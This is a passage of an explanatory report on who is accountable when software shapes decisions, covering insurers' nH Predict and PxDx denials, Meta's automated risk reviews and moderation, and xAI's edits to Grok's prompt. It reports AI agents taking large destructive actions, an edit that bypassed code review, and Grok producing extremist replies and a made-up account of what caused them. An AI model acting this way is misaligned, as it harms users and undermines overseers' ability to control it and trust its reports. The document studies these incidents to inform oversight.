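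A Senate investigation reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the software tool nH Predict. UnitedHealth started using both on the same date, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from that of naviHealth's staff and policies.

### What the reversal rate can show

The complaint alleges that about 90% of the nH Predict denials patients challenged were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980 on appeal, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from about 0.2% to almost 100%. News reports and social media posts often describe nH Predict as having a "90% error rate", but the figure is the alleged reversal rate for appealed denials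 only.

Other figures narrow the range a little. Potter cites data for all Medicare Advantage plans in 2023, and a congressional committee chair cited figures for Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans in the letter that ProPublica reported in May 2023. Neither set gives separate figures for nH Predict or PxDx.

| Denials | Share that patients appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Reversals per 10,000 denials |
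|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as the complaint alleges | 0.2% | 90% | 18 |
| All Medicare Advantage plans, 2023 | about 12% | over 80% | about 960 |
| Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans | about 20% | about 80% | about 1,600 |

The 0.2% appeal rate may not describe nH Predict patients. PBS News Hour reported the same rate in federal data on more than 49 million insurance denials from 2021.

People who appeal are also not a random sample. They may have stronger cases, or relatives with the time to pursue them, while very sick patients may give up on strong cases. An appeal can succeed because of a document that the first reviewer never had. A reversal shows that the denial was faulty, but it shows a fault in nH Predict only if nH Predict caused the denial, which is disputed. A high reversal rate does show that a second review often changes the result. If few patients appeal, a company's denials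 will rarely get that review.

### The doctor's name and the people behind the rule

According to the former employees, Cigna's doctors were reviewers in name only, with neither the time nor the information to change a result. They might have had the authority to take a claim out of the batch, but without the file they could not know which one to remove. In the UnitedHealth case, the alleged target may have limited staff's authority in practice, because those who could depart from the estimate might have been penalised for doing so.

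Van Terheyden's letter named a medical director but did not mention that Muney's team had drawn up the list or that other officials decided what to add to it. A former official who helped conceive PxDx said that some executives thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone", and that the legal department approved it. These people could have explained or changed the rule. The medical director could explain very little about van Terheyden's case, yet is the person a patient would blame, like the operator in Elish's moral crumple zone. The director's signature also lets the company say that a doctor made the decision. The EU's highest court has looked beyond who formally makes a decision, ruling that a credit score can itself be the decision when a lender relies on it heavily.

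Patients may not know which system refused them. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reported that in 2025 a federal judge in California accepted Cigna's argument that three people suing over PxDx lacked standing to claim that the system had denied their treatment. Cigna supported its argument with a sworn statement from one of its own doctors, but patients have no comparable way to find out for themselves.

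A lawsuit can change that through discovery, the stage before trial when a court can order each side to hand over documents and answer questions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, required UnitedHealth to identify the people who helped develop and approve nH Predict, the members of its internal AI Review Board and the employees who train staff to use the tool. UnitedHealth had objected that the board was irrelevant to a contract dispute. The company also had to name the doctors and coordinators behind the decisions to end coverage for 300 patients, and hand over records of coordinators' pay, evaluation and discipline since November 2017. Those records should help show whether staff had to stay close to the tool's estimates.

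The court did not require UnitedHealth to produce the tool's source code, data or rules, or the medical guidelines behind it. The plaintiffs can therefore learn who built and approved nH Predict without seeing exactly how it works. The names may be more useful for accountability, because lawyers can question a designer under oath about what the company wanted the tool to do. But the order came more than two years after the suit began, and discovery gives information to the parties without automatically making it available to patients or the public.

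The plaintiffs obtained this order because UnitedHealth had promised human review. Federal Medicare law displaced most of their state-law claims, and the surviving claims rest on plan documents stating that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. A written promise of human review can mislead patients if the review doesn't happen, but it also gives them a commitment to enforce in court.

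### The lawsuits in 2026

Neither case has produced a ruling on its central allegation or, as of the latest filings, a decision on whether the plaintiffs may represent a whole class of patients.

The plaintiffs in the California case against Cigna allege that its doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). In the 2025 ruling, the court dismissed several of their legal claims and let others proceed. Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two plaintiffs. By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed that arguments over class status run from October 2026 to March 2027. The court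 has set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases share documents and witness interviews.

The UnitedHealth plaintiffs seek money partly because, they say, members overpaid. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they argue that members paid premiums for review by clinicians, but the company used nH Predict instead. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts decline to reconsider prices that a company has filed with a regulator. On 1 September the court let it add this defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar suit.

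### California's SB 1120 and Medicare's WISeR pilot

California has tried to specify what the doctor must do. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make those decisions. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An insurer's tool may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients, and regulators may inspect the tool.

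The law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer cannot avoid it by arguing that code-matching is not AI. A doctor who signed a batch of denials without opening the files would not meet its standard. But the law sets no minimum time for a review and does not require denial letters to identify who wrote the software's rules. Federal law also largely keeps states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans and self-funded employer plans, so the law does not cover many UnitedHealth and Cigna patients.

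The federal government is extending software-assisted review to traditional Medicare, which has seldom required prior authorisation. Its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot began in six states in January 2026 and is due to last six years. Private technology companies use AI and other software to screen requests for selected services, including skin substitutes, some nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. Software can support an approval, but only a licensed clinician can recommend against payment. Providers can resubmit a refused request as often as they like. They can also skip prior authorisation, in which case the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

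WISeR thus allows only people to issue refusals, as SB 1120 does. But the clinicians work for the companies, which earn a share of the money Medicare saves when they prevent care it considers wasteful. Medicare adjusts the payments for quality and can audit the decisions. An audit could measure how often clinicians overrule the software. It could also measure how long they spend on each refusal, which ProPublica had to get from leaked spreadsheets.

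## Meta: automating product risk reviews and content moderation

American insurers often have to involve a doctor when they refuse care. A federal order also requires Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, to assess the privacy risks of every product change before launch, but it does not require a person to do this. By 2025 Meta was handing much of the work to software. In 2026 it began a similar change in content moderation, the work of deciding which posts break its rules.

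### How people reviewed product changes

For years, Meta's product teams could not release new features or changes to algorithms until teams of reviewers approved them. According to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, a May 2025 report that drew on internal documents, the reviewers checked whether a change could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content.

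Meta's *Privacy progress update*, in the edition with figures for the end of 2023, describes the privacy part of this process. Privacy experts from several departments evaluated each project and decided what had to change before launch. If people disagreed about a risk or its remedy, they had to take the dispute to senior managers and ultimately to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Meta was then reviewing about 1,200 products, features and data practices a month, so very few disputes can have reached him. Still, a reviewer who refused to give way could force someone more senior to learn about the problem and decide.

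### What the FTC order requires

The privacy reviews grew out of two settlements with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC issued its first order against Facebook (now Meta) in 2012. In 2019 the government alleged that Facebook had broken that order, partly by misleading users about how much control they had over their data. The company settled and accepted a stricter version, the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), which runs until at least April 2040.

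Under the order, Meta must review each new or modified product, service or practice before implementing it. The review has to cover the risks to users' information, the safeguards, and whether users receive enough notice and, where necessary, give consent. If the risk is material, as with products for minors or products that use health data, Meta must also write a Privacy Review Statement. The statement must list any known safeguards that Meta rejected and give the reason for each.

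| Duty | Who must perform it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Meta | A record of each product it reviewed and launched, with the safeguards and the decision |
| Report | Its compliance officers | A quarterly summary of the Privacy Review Statements and a list of all decisions, for the chief executive and the assessor |
| Assess | An outside assessor whom the FTC can approve or reject | A judgement every two years on whether the programme works, which may not rest mainly on management's word |
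| Supervise | A committee of independent directors | Quarterly meetings with the assessor, partly without management present |
| Certify | The chief executive and the compliance officers | A signed statement each quarter and each year that Meta complies |

The FTC (2019) majority wrote that this arrangement "requires accountability at the individual level", because Zuckerberg could face civil and criminal penalties for a false certificate. But the order also limits what he has to know. For the quarterly certificate, he may rely only on personal knowledge, summaries of the compliance officers' reports, significant issues from incident reports, and statements from "knowledgeable personnel". At 1,200 reviews a month, each quarterly certificate covers about 3,600 decisions, so its value depends on the lower-level staff who know what happened.

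The order covers only privacy, not misinformation, and it protects children only where their personal information is involved, so Meta has more freedom to change its other risk reviews. The order also does not specify that reviewers must be human. Another clause lists "manual reviews" among the ways to monitor outside app developers, so the drafters could have asked for them here too. The order even requires Meta to adjust its programme to take account of more efficient technology. Facebook's *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) reports that the first outside assessment also recommended more use of technology, along with a stronger oversight role for the privacy staff as an independent compliance function.

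### The new process, from questionnaire to launch

Meta had automated some reviews before the change that NPR reported. Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* for 2024 describes software that drew on past reviews of similar projects. The company was then handling about 1,400 reviews a month.

Suppose a team wants Instagram to show users which of their friends are nearby. The feature is invented, but the steps follow an internal slide that NPR obtained:

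1. The team fills in a questionnaire about the project. It might ask whether the feature uses location data and whether teenagers can use it.
2. In most cases the team receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies the areas of risk.
3. The decision includes requirements. For this feature they might be to ask for consent, delete location data after a fixed time and switch the feature off by default for teenagers.
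4. The team itself verifies that it has met the requirements, then launches.
5. People review the project only in some cases, such as when it involves new risks or the team wants more feedback.

A reviewer might have asked whether an abusive former partner could use the feature to find someone. If nobody wrote a question or requirement about that, the team could get approval without considering it.

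In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Michel Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, later described a larger role for the software. He wrote that it can fill in key documents in advance, find the requirements that apply to a product and scan for problems while engineers are still writing the code. This could catch mistakes that a single review before launch would miss. But if software both drafts the description of a product and assesses the product, something missing from the description may also be missing from the assessment.

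The product team is now best placed to notice such a gap. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritise privacy. Krieger added that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Meta says privacy is a core part of how it evaluates engineering teams, but NPR reports that Meta also judges product teams on how quickly they launch. The effect of these incentives depends on how much weight managers give each measure.

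### What NPR and Meta disagree about

According to the documents, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. It was considering automation even for reviews involving AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. A former executive told NPR that launching more products faster, with "less rigorous scrutiny and opposition", would create higher risks. A current employee close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible". Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more sympathetic. She said that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, but that people must check it.

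Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", keeping human expertise for new and complex issues, and auditing the decisions that people did not review. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, went further, telling the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said people write down in advance the decisions that need no nuanced discussion, and the system applies them.

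The two accounts agree on more than this exchange suggests. Sherman confirmed that the process uses a questionnaire and gives an instant decision, and said it would initially cover privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security. NPR reports that Protti had described automating reviews and giving product teams more say in 90% of cases as a way to "simplify decision-making". In 2026 Protti wrote that manual processes should be the fallback rather than the default.

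Whether AI "decides" depends partly on what counts as a decision. Sherman means the choice of a rule, such as how soon a product must delete data, while the critics mean the approval of a particular launch. Meta's position is convincing if the system only applies fixed rules to clear answers, but weaker if AI also works out which rules apply, as Protti's description suggests. Suppose the Instagram feature guessed that two friends were close together because their phones used the same wifi network. A person may have written the rule on location data, but software would have to recognise that it applied to the feature.

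NPR and Sherman also give different accounts of who sends a project to a human reviewer. NPR reports that product teams decide, while Sherman says issues go to people when the automated review flags them or has no rule for them. Both routes may exist, but a team in a hurry has a reason not to ask for another review, so the safeguard of human review depends heavily on how well the software detects new issues.

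The accounts also differ on how much people check afterwards. Protti writes that AI usually does a "first pass" and experts double-check it for accuracy, but does not say how many launches the experts check or how often they change the result. They probably check a sample, since it would make little sense to call manual review a fallback if they examined every launch. Meta could settle much of the argument by publishing how often its auditors would have rejected a launch that the software approved.

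Users in the European Union may be less affected by the change. NPR reports that, according to an internal announcement, Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would continue to make decisions about products and data there.

### Staff cuts in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 Meta began cutting more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Protti told staff in a memo that replacing "bespoke, manual reviews" with a more consistent and automated process had made compliance more accurate and reliable, so "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did". CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees* reported that the cuts affected managers of product risk programmes, a shared services team and the Global Security and Privacy team, which Meta merged with two others.

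AI may not have been the main reason. Radical Compliance points out that the quoted parts of the memo mention automation but not AI, and that Meta had hired heavily in the early 2020s. The company may simply have organised its compliance work better. Protti's claim about accuracy is plausible, since automated checks can outperform human approval in some settings, such as coding tools, but the published extracts contain no error rates.

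Even if accuracy improved, the cuts could weaken the FTC order. The affected teams seem to be the ones responsible for complying with the 2019 settlement, in which Meta paid $5 billion, according to Radical Compliance. Zuckerberg's certificates rely on statements from knowledgeable staff. Meta must also keep any document that calls its compliance into question, and must let the FTC interview any employee who agrees. These provisions are useful only if some employees know enough about individual launches to write such a document or answer the FTC's questions.

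In January 2026 Zuckerberg and other executives drew up a far larger plan, Project OT, to have AI take over much of the staff's daily work. A Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), reports that executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%. Meta laid off 10% of its employees in May but stopped planning a second round in November. By then employees were in open revolt, and internal data suggested that AI agents were not raising productivity as much as executives had hoped.

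InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026) also summarises figures that Reuters obtained from the period when Meta was adopting these tools. Changes to internal code rose by 220% in a year, but new or updated features reaching users rose by only 36%. Major technical incidents and possible data leaks increased by 40%, and the time staff spent fixing them rose by 70%. Internal documents also described AI agents taking large-scale destructive actions that a person would have been unlikely to take.

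The figures don't support blaming the rise in incidents on weaker product review. If they cover the same period, incidents grew only slightly faster than features, so the number of incidents per feature barely changed (1.40 ÷ 1.36 ≈ 1.03). The incidents may also have come from agents working on internal systems, and product review would not have prevented those.

The revolt shows that staff could still influence a decision at Meta when thousands of them objected to the same plan. But only a few people may know about the risk of a single product, and if the software approves its launch, there may be no reviewer whose job is to object.

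### What the FTC could do

To examine the automated reviews, the FTC can ask for Meta's quarterly privacy reports, demand the assessor's documents and require further reports under oath. The assessor must also judge any safeguard, including product review, that Meta changes partway through an assessment period. Under the order's timetable, the two-year period that covers most of the move to automated reviews should end around April 2027, and the assessment is due within 60 days of that date.

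The FTC could also try to rewrite the order, for example to specify which launches need a human reviewer. Its *Proposed Decision and Order* records that, under former chair Lina Khan, the agency had already asked Meta to show why the terms should not be modified again. But the 2020 order does not require Meta to publish the reports or the assessments, so the public could remain unaware of a serious weakness even if the assessor found one.

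### Content moderation in 2026

Meta reviews the risks of a product before launch and moderates what users post afterwards. For moderation, it has long used software to find violations and paid people, many of them at outside companies such as Accenture, to review posts. In March 2026 it announced that it would rely less on those companies and more on advanced AI, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, citing the Financial Times, reports that by June large language models had replaced half of all requests for human review, and that Meta planned to have AI handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year.

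Meta justifies the change by arguing that AI makes better decisions. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that in early tests AI found more than twice as many posts offering adult sexual services as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which any review team had caught. Meta says it compares each system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys the system only after it has consistently done better than existing methods. People still write the policies and make certain serious decisions, such as the final decision when a user appeals against losing an account.

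*Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises a much more negative account that employees gave the Guardian in November. They said the AI often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. Some "skeleton teams" had only half or two-thirds of their former staff. One employee had repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem, then discovered that those teams no longer existed. Another said it had become much harder for users to reach someone who could help, even if they knew someone at Meta.

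Meta answered that in its latest tests the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more actual violations. It added that users can still appeal.

The employees and Meta could both be right. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes in a test, 90 on posts in English and 10 on posts in other languages. If the AI makes 72 mistakes in English and 15 in other languages, its total of 87 is 13% lower, but it makes 50% more mistakes than the human reviewers in other languages. Employees who deal with those languages would see the system get worse.

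To check Meta's figures, an outsider would need the original numbers and the results for each language, country and type of violation. A 13% reduction means little unless one knows how many mistakes people made and whether Meta counted all mistakes or only wrongful removals. The results would also have to show how serious the mistakes were, because removing a harmless joke and leaving up a threat of violence are very different errors.

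The outsider would also need to know which people the AI was compared with. An experienced reviewer with plenty of time is harder to outperform than a contractor rushing through a queue. Someone must also decide which answers are correct, and if the reviewers in the comparison do this, the AI can't score better than they do, however good it is. A fair test would give the AI and the reviewers the same random sample of posts, then have separate experts judge the answers without knowing which came from software.

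Test results may also differ from performance in use, because people change their wording to avoid detection and news events lead to unfamiliar posts. Meta could publish figures on appeals and reversals for each language. But appeals are an incomplete guide, as they are in health insurance, and they reveal little about harmful posts that the system missed, so experts would also have to sample posts that stayed up.

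The leaders of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, asked for some of this evidence in the spring. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues saw potential benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and less exposure of human reviewers to disturbing material. They urged Meta to publish its test results, showing how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones, and to accept independent oversight, which they offered to provide.

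Better test results would not resolve the complaint of the employee who couldn't find the right team, which was about how hard it is to see who is in control. A user has even less chance than an employee of finding out who is responsible for the system that removed their post.

### Does a written rule show who is in control?

Meta's product reviews now depend on rules that people write in advance. The 2026 edition of Meta's *Privacy progress update* describes hundreds of reusable requirements in a system that handles about 1,800 reviews a month. When a new product raises a question that the requirements don't cover, senior experts decide what to do and Meta turns their decision into a requirement, which can then settle the same question for many later products.

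This could make control easier to see. An assessor who wanted to know how Meta treats location data could read the relevant requirement and ask who wrote it, who approved it and when. Under the older process, the assessor might have had to compare thousands of sometimes inconsistent decisions by different teams. A single bad rule, like averaging in Robodebt, would also show up in many products.

But the person who writes a rule may know nothing about the products it is later applied to. Suppose someone uses the Instagram feature to find and attack a former partner. The person who wrote the location rule was thinking about how long to keep data. The product manager met every requirement on the list, and the engineers who built the review system never saw the feature. Each can reasonably explain their own work, but none of them considered the danger to the former partner. This is Thompson's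 problem of many hands, even though every rule has an author. A human review would at least have had a reviewer who could be asked why they approved the launch, and perhaps a record of a colleague's objection.

The FTC order doesn't fully solve this. In a Privacy Review Statement, Meta has to explain why it rejected other safeguards, but only those it knew about. Human reviewers who argue over a launch are likely to suggest several. If nobody suggests any, Meta can file a shorter statement without breaking the order, and an investigator will learn less from it.

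Disagreements may also reach senior managers less often. In the edition covering 2024, Meta described how disputes could go up to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In the risk review passage of the 2026 edition, it mentions neither disagreements nor the chief executive, though it may only have shortened the text. If fewer disputes do reach Zuckerberg, he will have less personal knowledge to draw on when certifying that the programme works.

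Meta could keep the advantages of written rules and still have people argue over some launches. It could record who wrote and approved each requirement, and who on each product team decided not to ask for a manual review. The outside assessor could also pick a random sample of automated approvals for experts to review from scratch before launch. At the current rate, a 5% sample would be about 90 launches a month.

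## xAI's Grok: changes to a chatbot's instructions without review

One written requirement at Meta can decide the same question for many products. A chatbot's standing instructions have a wider effect, because one added sentence can change the answers every user gets. In 2025 such changes repeatedly caused trouble at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which runs the chatbot Grok. Grok has its own website and apps, and also replies publicly when users tag it on X, the social network xAI owns.

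### How one edit reaches every user

A system prompt is text that a company places before every conversation with its chatbot, usually where users can't see it. It tells the model its name, which tools it can use and how to treat certain subjects. Software sends the prompt to the model with each user message, so an edit applies from the next reply to anyone on that service, although the model itself is unchanged. Someone in a hurry would edit the prompt rather than retrain the model, because training often takes weeks or months, according to *Make The Prompt Public*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

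Suppose instead that the owner of a news service with 50 editors wants them to ignore every source that accuses the owner of spreading misinformation. The owner has to tell all 50. Some may ask for a reason or keep using the sources, and any of them could show the instruction to a rival newspaper. With a chatbot, one person types the instruction and no other employee has to carry it out. Unless the company requires a second person to approve the edit, nobody has the chance to question it. The model is a poor substitute for a second person, since experiments suggest that models follow improper instructions more readily than people do.

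### February 2025: an instruction to ignore critics

In February 2025 users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could find it because xAI deliberately let users read the prompt.

Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", believing it would help. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI, a competitor, and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out. Babuschkin said that Musk had not been involved and that "the system is working as it should".

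Babuschkin had a point, since the open prompt let outsiders catch the edit and xAI removed it quickly. But the public was doing a second engineer's job, and only after the instruction had gone live. Blaming the change on a new employee's poor grasp of company culture also drew attention away from whoever had let that employee rewrite the chatbot's instructions alone. The employee was in much the same position as the operator in Elish's moral crumple zone, except that xAI did not name the employee. Outsiders had only Babuschkin's word that nobody senior had asked for the change.

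### May 2025: someone circumvents the code review

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X. Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions. One person had asked about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Musk had repeatedly promoted similar claims.

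xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" that broke its internal policies. In the statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, the company said that someone had circumvented its "existing code review process for prompt changes". xAI therefore had a review step, and somebody had bypassed it, but the company held all the evidence of the breach. It did not name the person responsible or explain how they had got past the review.

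Grok told users that a "rogue employee" had made the change, but this is not evidence, because a chatbot can produce a plausible story without information about what happened inside the company. The instruction that circulated online also came from Grok, and AI Futures Project warns that Grok may have invented or misquoted it.

xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and where anyone can see the dated history of each file. It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. A monitoring team would also work around the clock to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

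The May edit was easy to notice because it affected Grok's answers to questions that had nothing to do with South Africa. A instruction limited to questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer, so publishing the prompts was a sensible response. AI Futures Project argued that with a public prompt nobody could add such an instruction "without everyone knowing". Within two months, events at xAI showed that this is true only if the company publishes everything.

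### July 2025: the published prompt was incomplete

In June, after Grok said that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. On 6 or 7 July (reports differ), xAI instructed Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. When users complained that Grok had moved to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*), Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, was able to point to this edit almost at once.

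On 8 July the Grok bot on X praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed old instructions rather than the new line about political incorrectness. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had accidentally brought the old instructions back into use. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it answered hateful posts in the same tone. The company identified these lines through experiments, including "ablations", or removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour stops.

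The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed that the line about offending people had never appeared in the published history, so Grok had been running on instructions the public could not see. Willison thought this happened because xAI updated the public copy by hand, and he recommended publishing it automatically. If xAI's account is right, an outsider who relied on the published text would have blamed the wrong sentence, though nobody outside the company could rule out that the visible edit also contributed.

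The incident also tested the other two remedies. xAI said that it noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and that the update was live for 16 hours, which means until about 3 p.m., so Grok kept posting for at least three hours after staff noticed. If the monitoring team existed by then, it either could not switch the bot off or was slow to do so. This time xAI blamed a faulty update and did not accuse anyone of bypassing review. The extra checks may not have covered the code that assembled the prompt, or a reviewer may have approved the update without seeing what it would bring back.

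xAI changed the instructions again on 11 July, telling Grok not to trust the mainstream media blindly, and on 15 July it restored an earlier version that allowed politically incorrect answers.

### What happened to the promises

Later changes to Grok were harder to trace. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) repeatedly asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of a statement, rejected by mainstream biology, that presents migration as a genetic threat to ethnic groups. Around the end of October 2025, Grok's website gave ratings anywhere from 10 to 92. By 8–11 November, the ratings had settled between 70 and 75. Over the same period, the average rating through Grok's API, the connection that programmers use, stayed at 24.8. This suggests that xAI had changed something about the website rather than the model. Musk had shared a post about a prompt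 update on 7 November, but the researchers found no official documentation and could not tell whether the prompt was the cause.

xAI last updated its public collection of prompts in December 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety and used evidence up to 3 June. Six months without an update might mean that xAI had left the prompts alone. That seems unlikely for a company that had changed them at least three times in the first half of July 2025. Willison (2026) wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major AI company publishing the prompts of its chat systems, while the institute still credited xAI with regular releases. Willison's description was closer to the practical position. The old prompts were still public, but nobody could rely on them to know Grok's current instructions.

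There is less evidence about the monitoring team and the extra checks. xAI (2025) wrote in its safety framework that it monitors Grok's public conversations on X and responds rapidly to risks, but it gave no staffing levels or response times. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company, though a team that watches for bad answers might not count as one. Internal checks on prompt edits leave no public trace, so outsiders could not confirm that xAI had added any. The framework's list of information that xAI may publish includes test results and the share of its code that AI writes, but not prompts.

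xAI did not give up publication altogether. In July 2026 users discovered that its coding tool could upload whole folders of their files, including passwords, to the company's storage. xAI disabled the feature and soon released the tool's entire code. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, had still seen no official explanation of why the tool did this.

### What published prompts allow outsiders to test

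Published prompts are useful evidence when they are complete. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how New York Times reporters used Grok's past prompts to recreate earlier versions and ask them 41 political questions. By 11 July 2025, the edits had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. When the reporters asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, the version with the May prompt said it could not answer without "neutral statistics", while the version from 6 July named the left. A business version of Grok without these instructions gave more neutral answers.

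This kind of test can separate the effect of a prompt edit from the effect of changes in the model, which ordinary users cannot do. But outsiders can test only the prompts they have. A test using xAI's public prompt history would have missed the old lines that the company blamed for "MechaHitler".

Leaked prompts are a poor replacement for published ones. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) compared versions of the prompts for Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found that an average of 1,319 words changed between official releases of one model line. In a series that consisted only of leaks, the average was 15,049, more than eleven times as many. Some of that gap may be real text that Anthropic leaves out, since its published prompts omit the descriptions of Claude's tools. Even so, someone who relied on leaks would get a very different idea of how often and how much the company changes its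 instructions.

### Who ordered the edit?

Publishing the complete prompt would still not show who wanted it changed. The best evidence about Musk's role comes from his own posts. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates (WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025)). On 12 July 2025 Musk wrote that he had "spent several hours" trying to solve Grok's problems through the system prompt. A more discreet owner could have made the same requests without leaving public evidence.

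This also limits what code review can do. A second engineer can stop a colleague from acting alone, which is the problem xAI described in May. But a reviewer who works for the owner may have little choice about approving an edit the owner wants. Review would still mean that a second person knew about the edit and perhaps objected in writing, but the public history contains no record of either.

| What an outsider wants to know | What xAI's public history shows | Record that would answer the question |
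|---|---|---|
| Which instructions is Grok using now? | The text that staff last uploaded | Automatic publication of the full assembled prompt, which an auditor compares with the live system |
| When did an edit take effect? | The date of the upload | A log of when each version went live and on which service |
| Who wanted the edit, and why? | Nothing reliable | A change record naming the requester, author and approver, with the reason |
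| Did anyone object? | Nothing | Reviewers' comments, including those on edits that xAI rejected |
| Did training change the answers? | Nothing | A description of the intended behaviour, a log of training changes, and the same test questions before and after each release |

Publishing every name could expose junior engineers to harassment, so xAI could publish job titles and give the names to an auditor or regulator. An engineer could still enter a false name or leave out a phone call from the owner, but that would mean lying in a record that investigators could check against messages and other people's memories.

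### Steering through training

Some changes to a chatbot's behaviour are made outside its prompt. In April 2025, tests showed that Grok no longer described Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that the company had used further training or another hidden control. The tests are weak evidence of deliberate steering, because The Decoder gives no numbers for them and a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next. When someone asked xAI to disclose such controls as well, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

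Musk has been open about wanting to shape Grok through training. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) records that he invited users to post "divisive facts" for this purpose, meaning claims that were politically incorrect but true. If xAI trained Grok on the replies, its answers could shift without any change to its prompt. The shift would also be harder to reverse than a prompt edit, because there would be no single sentence to delete.

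AI Futures Project recommends that companies also publish a specification, a document setting out the values and behaviour they want training to produce. OpenAI and Anthropic do this, but the Future of Life Institute found no detailed specification for Grok. Outsiders could compare Grok's answers with such a document. However, a company could publish one specification and train its model on another, so AI Futures Project proposes punishing companies that lie and protecting employees who reveal it.

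Under its framework, xAI lets employees report breaches anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. But the framework deals mainly with malicious use and loss of control over AI, so an engineer who objected to a politically slanted prompt might find that the prompt broke none of the framework's rules.

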